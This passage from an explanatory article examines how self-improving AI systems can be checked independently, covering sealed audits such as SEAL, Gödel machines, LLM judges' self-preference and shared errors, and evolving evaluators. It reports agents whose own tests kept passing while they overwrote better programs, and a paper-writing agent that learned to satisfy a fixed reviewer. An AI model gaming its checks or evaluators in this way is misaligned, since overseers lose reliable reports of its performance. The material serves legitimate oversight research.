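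Some models never found a working program, and others found one and then overwrote it. In one Breakout run, the program written by DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached 17.6 points, fell to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and finished at 12.2. The pass rate on its own tests stayed near 100% throughout.

Guo and colleagues also tried two rules for keeping the tests reliable. One allowed only changes that made the tests stricter, and the other required each program to beat a trivial baseline. On Breakout, both rules led to lower final scores than no rule for four of the six models tested. An agent can write stricter tests for situations that rarely occur in the real game, and a program can beat a trivial baseline while being much worse than the version it replaces.

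### A sealed audit that answers with one bit

The team's own remedy is a sealed audit called SEAL. The agent still writes tests and uses them for debugging, but they no longer decide what goes into service. Instead, fixed software outside the agent's control plays a set of hidden games with the incumbent and the candidate. If b is the incumbent's average score and c the candidate's, SEAL accepts the candidate when

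c ≥ b − max(δ_min, ρ × |b|)

Here ρ is the permitted loss relative to the incumbent's score, and δ_min is a minimum allowance for scores near zero. After a rejection, SEAL keeps the old program and the old tests. The agent learns only whether the audit accepted or rejected its candidate. The hidden games are separate from those the researchers used to measure final performance.

On Breakout, all six models had higher final scores with the sealed audit than with no protection. For Gemini-3-Flash, the average rose from 7.9 to 30.0. In 12 further comparisons, with four models and three other games, the sealed audit did better in nine, equally well in two and slightly worse in one.

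In another version of the experiment, the agents also saw the numerical audit scores after a rejection. Final scores on Breakout were lower for five of the six models and unchanged for the sixth. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro had the largest drop, from 35.1 to 12.7. The size of that drop means little, because each average comes from only three runs and the model's results under the sealed audit spanned about 52 points. The stronger evidence is that no model did better with the scores revealed, probably because agents can optimize for a score they see, while a rejection alone does not show which changes would raise it.

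### How much the agents' own tests helped

Those Breakout comparisons gave some arrangements more candidate programs than others, so some of the gain might have come from extra attempts. Guo and colleagues therefore ran a smaller trial with four models and equal numbers of candidates. It included an update gate that used the agent's own tests and kept the current program and its tests whenever a candidate failed.

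| Arrangement | Average final score on Breakout | Average drop from the run's best version to its last |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 7.7 | 6.9 |
| Gate using the agent's own tests | 13.9 | 0.5 |
| Sealed audit | 15.4 | 0.4 |

The gate with self-written tests achieved about 80% of the sealed audit's gain, and for DeepSeek-V4-Flash it did very slightly better than the sealed audit. The best versions found were about equally good under all three arrangements, so the gates helped mainly by stopping later edits from overwriting good programs. A system without outside test data can still gain a lot if it doesn't replace a working version too readily. However, this was a pilot on one game, and in the earlier, unequal comparison the same kind of gate did worse than no gate for three of the five models that finished.

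In a longer DeepSeek-V4-Flash run, the sealed audit also wrongly accepted a second version, whose audit score had risen from 12.7 to 14.2 but whose real performance had fallen from 17.6 to 13.8. It then rejected all 19 later candidates, whose audit scores were between 5.7 and 8.0. This prevented further losses but left the run with a version worse than the first one it had accepted.

Part of the weakness comes from SEAL's acceptance rule, which compares measured scores without allowing for chance and lets small losses add up over successive updates. The lender could fix both problems with the non-inferiority test and the comparison with a frozen reference model described earlier.

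### A limit on what visible evidence can show

Guo and colleagues also prove a limit on any gate that relies only on evidence the agent can see. It uses the *total variation distance* (TV), the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Here the two distributions describe the evidence that good candidates produce and the evidence that harmful candidates produce. The distance is 0 if the evidence looks the same in both cases and 1 if it always tells them apart. For any gate,

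false rejection rate + false acceptance rate ≥ 1 − TV

Suppose the lender's system runs its own tests on each candidate and reports only whether the candidate passed all of them. Good candidates pass 90% of the time and harmful ones 70%, so the distance is 0.2. A gate that accepts every passing candidate rejects 10% of good candidates and accepts 70% of harmful ones. The two error rates add up to 80%, exactly the limit.

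Any gate rejects candidates that produce certain results. With a distance of 0.2, harmful candidates can produce those results at most 20 percentage points more often than good ones do. If the gate rejects 10% of good candidates, it therefore rejects at most 30% of harmful ones and lets at least 70% through. A stricter gate catches more harmful candidates only by rejecting more good ones. At this distance, the share of good candidates rejected and the share of harmful ones accepted always add up to at least 80%, so at least one of these error rates is 40% or more.

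More tests help only if they provide new information. If the lender's system had ten sets of tests that each passed 90% of good and 70% of harmful candidates, independently of one another, the distance would rise from 0.2 to about 0.59. If all ten sets rested on the same mistaken assumption and always agreed, it would stay at 0.2.

The inequality doesn't give the distance for any real system, so it doesn't prove that self-audits are always uninformative. A system that sees reliable loan outcomes for a fair sample of applicants may be able to tell good updates from bad ones very well. The limit depends on the evidence, so a human reviewer who saw only the same test results would face it too. The researchers also point out that the inequality doesn't show SEAL is the best or only solution. An outside audit reduces errors only if its results differ between good and harmful updates, so a sealed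 file of 20 easy applications might add almost nothing.

### Schmidhuber's Gödel machine

A formal proof seems to avoid the conflict of interest, because its validity doesn't depend on who wrote it. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a theoretical program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful.

The program starts with an ordinary problem solver, a proof searcher and a set of axioms. The axioms describe the hardware, the initial software, whatever is known about the environment, and a *utility function* u, which gives a value to possible futures. A typical utility function is the total reward the machine can expect over its remaining lifetime. The proof searcher works through possible rewrites and proofs until it proves a statement of this form:

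u(switch to the rewrite now) > u(keep the current program and go on searching)

The machine then carries out the rewrite. The right-hand side includes the value of any better rewrite that the search might find later, so the proof also shows that switching now is better than waiting. Schmidhuber therefore calls such a rewrite globally optimal. A rewrite can even replace the proof searcher, in which case the proof must account for the effect on all later rewrites.

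The machine has to ignore every change that it can't prove useful. This would be a limitation even with unlimited computing power, because by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic contains true statements that it cannot prove. A real machine would also run out of time or memory during many proofs. Schmidhuber replies that if no proof of a rewrite's usefulness exists, people cannot do much either. But people often adopt useful changes based on tests, without proof.

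A proof also doesn't establish that the utility function describes what the owner wants. Suppose the lender defines utility as the number of first payments that arrive on time. The machine could correctly prove that a rewrite increases this number, even if the rewrite approves the oversized loans that nearly wiped out the profit in the earlier example. The axioms can be wrong too. If one states that the income field always holds annual income, a valid proof can lead to a false conclusion about the partner firm's customers, and checking the proof more carefully would not reveal this mistake or the one in the utility function.

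The machine can't be relied on to correct its own goal either. It may replace its utility function only if it proves that the new one is better according to the old one. A machine whose utility function counts first payments would switch to counting full repayments only if that brought in more first payments. Schmidhuber also mentions environments in which endlessly repeating one simple action earns the most reward. There the machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher, which is an improvement under its utility function.

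Statistical Gödel Machines replace the proof with a statistical test but have the same limit. Wu and colleagues specify that a certificate issued under one evaluation rule cannot authorize a change to that rule, so someone has to justify the new rule separately.

Proofs are still an excellent check where people can state the goal exactly. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, point to proof assistants such as Lean, which verify each step of a mathematical proof by fixed rules, so it doesn't matter that a language model wrote it. Most research claims have no such checker. The survey examined 24 automated research systems, nine of which ran experiments in a closed loop. Seven of the nine only reran experiments mechanically, and the developers of an eighth claimed a check that no outsider had validated. The only one with an externally validated check in its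 loop predates language-model agents. These counts are approximate, because two people classifying the same systems often disagreed about how autonomous they were.

### Language models judging their own work

When there is no formal checker, developers often use a language model as the judge. The lender could have one read all 1,000 approved files each week instead of asking a credit officer to read 50. The judge may favour its own output or that of related models, and it may make the same mistakes as the model it judges.

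*Self-preference* is hard to measure because a model may be right to prefer its own answers if they are better, and a judge that cannot tell which answer is correct may seem biased by accident. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) separates these causes by replacing the judge's own wrong answer with a wrong answer from another model. If the judge prefers that answer just as often, it is uncertain rather than biased towards itself. In reproductions of four well-known studies, uncertainty explained an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference. Half of the results lost statistical significance, but some evidence of bias remained.

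Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tested self-preference with writing style removed from the comparison. Ten language models chose sets of constraints for a story from a shared pool, then judged one another's choices. Self-preference disappeared when the judges did not know who had made a choice. Labelling a choice as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another model's lowered its score, regardless of who had made it. The lender should therefore hide the source of anything it asks a model to judge.

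Hiding the source may not prevent self-preference in ordinary text, because a model can sometimes recognise its own writing. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that judges favoured their own output even when they followed a list of specific criteria, and that the bias was stronger for output they recognised. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) measures, in seven languages, how much more a judge favours a related model than human evaluators do, then subtracts the corresponding figure for six control judges. After this correction, most judges still favoured models from their own family. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) finds self-preference in every model it tested on tasks that combine images and text. Self-preference is probably smaller than early studies suggested, but using a judge from another developer is still a sensible precaution.

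### Mistakes that different judges share

A judge from another developer may still make the same mistakes as the model it judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examines questions that two models both got wrong and finds that they chose the same wrong answer more often if they came from the same developer or were individually accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also finds that errors become more similar as models become more capable. A better judge makes fewer mistakes, but it may share a larger proportion of them with the model it judges.

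A checking model misses more errors when it makes the same mistakes as the model it checks. Suppose the lender uses a language model to draft decisions on 2,000 applications and a second model to check them, and each is wrong on 10%. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on about 20 applications. If half of the checker's errors fall on the same applications as the first model's, both are wrong on 100. Those mistakes pass the check if the two models make the same error.

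Adding judges helps less than one might expect. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested a panel of nine language models from seven families on how pairs of short texts relate to each other. 100 people had already labelled each pair. The panel did not do meaningfully better than its best single member. If nine judges were each right 80% of the time, their majority vote would be wrong only 2% of the time if their errors were independent, but 20% of the time if they always made the same mistakes.

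A common formula shows how quickly shared errors reduce the value of a panel. If every pair of n judges has a correlation of r between their errors, the panel's average is as precise as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent judges. With a correlation of 0.44, nine judges are worth only two.

Even a different type of judge may not be much more independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares general language models with specialised decision models that grade work against written criteria. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model. Possible reasons include shared training data and criteria that every judge read too literally, but the results do not distinguish between them. The study covered only two decision models.

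### Letting the evaluator improve too

A fixed judge also has a weakness, because a system that keeps learning can eventually find out how to satisfy it. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes that the judge should improve along with the system it evaluates. The name comes from the Red Queen hypothesis in biology, that species must keep adapting because their competitors do.

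The method divides the search for better agents into periods. In each period, one frozen evaluator judges every agent while the search develops rival evaluators. At the end of the period, the method tests the evaluators on an *anchor*, a fixed set of cases with known correct answers that the agents' work cannot change. A rival replaces the current evaluator only if its estimated accuracy is higher after allowing for chance. After a replacement, the method discards every score that depended on the old evaluator.

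The lender would also need this last step. If the old evaluator gave the incumbent 0.80 and a stricter new evaluator gives the candidate 0.75, the candidate may still be better, so the new evaluator has to score both.

In one experiment, agents wrote scientific papers and a language model reviewer accepted or rejected them. When the reviewer was fixed, it eventually accepted all 75 of the writer's test papers, although it agreed with human decisions on only 78% of papers with known verdicts. When the reviewer could change, it agreed with human decisions on those papers more often, and the writer no longer had a single fixed reviewer to satisfy.

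Evolving evaluators also helped a little on tasks with objective tests. On 28 difficult, unseen programming tasks, an agent developed with an evolving code reviewer solved 23 (82.1%), compared with 21 (75.0%) for one developed with fixed evaluation, a difference of only two tasks.

The anchor cannot protect an evaluator from kinds of output that are missing from the anchor. The reviewer that best predicted human decisions, with 88% accuracy, accepted 45% of human-written papers but 64% to 86% of AI-written ones. In response, Iacob and colleagues collected the AI-written papers that a displaced reviewer had accepted and rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted about 30% of both kinds, but its accuracy on human-written papers was only 80%.

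Equal acceptance rates would be correct only if the AI-written papers were as good as the human ones. No human experts judged the AI-written papers, so the experiment cannot show whether the new reviewer was well calibrated or too harsh. The lender could face a similar problem if its model began to approve a type of loan that rarely appears in its anchor. Its staff would need to judge some of the new loans themselves and add them to the anchor.

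The guarantee for replacing an evaluator is also limited. If every estimate is within η of an evaluator's true accuracy on the anchor, a replacement can be at most 2η less accurate than its predecessor. If η is 3 percentage points, a replacement could lose up to 6 points of accuracy, and losses could add up over several replacements. Repeated use also makes the anchor less reliable, as with any test set. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that a weak or biased anchor lets evaluators drift.

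The Red Queen Gödel Machine paper argues against fixed evaluators but, like Guo and colleagues, calls for evidence that the learning system cannot change. SEAL uses that evidence to test each candidate directly, whereas the Red Queen Gödel Machine uses it to test the evaluator that judges the candidates, which adds a step where errors can enter.

### Ways to add independence

The lender can take several parts of the audit out of the learning system's hands. Each arrangement removes a different source of error.

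| Arrangement | What it prevents | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Risk staff keep the test cases and reveal only the verdict | The system choosing easy cases or fitting its updates to the test | Unrepresentative or outdated cases, and a badly chosen metric |
| A different model judges the results | Most of the bias towards the system's own output | Mistakes that both models make |
| People review a random sample | Errors that are common to language models but obvious to an expert | Rare faults, and errors in the records that the reviewers read |
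| Outside auditors test the system | Pressure from managers who want a release | Updates between audits, and anything the lender leaves out of its records |

Giving the risk staff separate custody of the test cases is usually the best place to start, because it takes few resources and works at every update. They also have to control the test software and the step that puts a model into service. Custody does not make the cases representative, so the file should also include outcomes from the small random sample of applicants whom the model would have refused.

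Before paying for a second model, the lender can measure how independent it is of the first. Both models judge a few hundred old applications with known answers, and staff count how many of the first model's errors the second one catches. A less accurate second model may catch more of them than a more accurate one that makes the same mistakes as the first. The count should cover each important type of application, because two models may make different mistakes on salaries but both misread income from self-employment.

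A human reviewer who reads 50 random approvals a week has only a 40% chance of seeing a fault that affects 1% of approvals. Reviewing refusals as well would reveal some mistakes that don't appear in approvals. The reviewer should also compare some files with original documents such as payslips. Otherwise, the reviewer has only the same data as the model and could miss a monthly income entered in the annual field.

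An outside auditor who tests one version in January has not tested the one in service in July, 26 updates later. The audit can stay valid longer if it also covers the update gate and the change plan. The auditor should choose some of the test cases, check that the version under test is the one in service, and see the log of rejected candidates. The lender's board should appoint the auditor, preferably for a fixed term, because an auditor whom the model's developers can replace after a bad report has a reason to be lenient.

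Checks that seem independent may share a weakness. If the risk staff, the second model and the auditor all work from the same log, they will all miss applications that never reached it. To look for shared weaknesses, the lender could deliberately train 20 harmful candidates, one of them on monthly incomes, and submit them to each check without any risk of release. Suppose the system's own tests catch eight, and a second model catches the same eight plus one more. The second model adds only one detection, and the 11 faults that both missed show where the lender needs a different kind of evidence. The exercise can't cover faults that nobody thought to plant.
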